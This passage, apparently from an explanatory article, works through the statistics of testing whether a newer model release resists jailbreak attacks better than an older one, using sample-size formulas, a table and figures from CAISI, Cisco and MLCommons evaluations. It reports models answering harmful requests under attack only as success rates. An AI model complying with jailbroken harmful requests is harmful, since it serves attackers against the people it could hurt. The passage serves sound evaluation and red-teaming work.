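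Finally, the analysis should be paired. Because each release receives the same requests, the tester can compare two releases by counting only the requests they handled differently. If the new release refused twelve requests that the old one answered, and answered two that the old one refused, the tester would judge improvement from that split of twelve to two.

### How many requests it would take

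Suppose the older release answers 94% of requests under some attack, as R1-0528 did for CAISI, and the newer one really answers 84%. A tester usually wants an 80% chance of detecting such a fall (the test's power) and no more than a 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none. If she gives each model its own random set of requests, the number she needs for each is approximately

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

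where p₁ is 0.94, p₂ is 0.84 and p̄ is their average, 0.89. The first square root comes to 0.442 and the second to 0.437. Multiplying, adding and squaring gives about 1.525, and dividing by 0.1² gives 152.5, so she needs 153 requests per model.

The number depends heavily on the size of the fall:

| Newer release's true rate, against 94% | Requests needed per model |
|---|---|
| 89% | 488 |
| 84% | 153 |
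| 74% | 52 |
| 64% | 28 |

A test with CAISI's 30 hacking requests would reliably detect only a fall of about 30 percentage points or more, and a test with Cisco's 50 requests only a fall of about 20 or more. If the success rate really fell from 94% to 84%, a test with 50 requests per model would find a statistically significant drop about 36% of the time, and a test with 30 about 23% of the time. A tester who found no significant change would therefore learn very little about whether the rate had fallen. Trying five jailbreaks on each of 50 requests doesn't give 250 independent results, because a model that refuses a request in one form is more likely to refuse it in another.

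Pairing, or comparing the two releases' responses request by request, can reduce the number of requests needed. In the best case, the newer release refuses everything the older one refused plus a further tenth of all the requests, and just under 80 requests are enough. If the two models' failures are unrelated, pairing doesn't help and the test needs about 156. Successive releases from one developer are probably somewhere between these cases. Even with pairing, a very small test is inadequate, because at least six requests must change outcome, all in the same direction, for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level. With 50 requests and a ten-point fall in the success rate, the best case produces six or more changes only 38% of the time.

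Comparing six releases in sequence takes five tests. If each test uses a 5% significance level, the risk of at least one false positive could be as high as 25%. Using a 1% level for each test keeps the overall risk to at most 5%, but raises the number of requests needed for an unpaired comparison from 153 to 228. MLCommons' benchmark has 264 requests, which would be enough.

The attack budget can matter more than any of this. In the ceiling example, where the chance of success per try fell from 40% to 10%, a tester would need only 32 requests per model to detect the change with one try per request, but about 1,500 with 50 tries.
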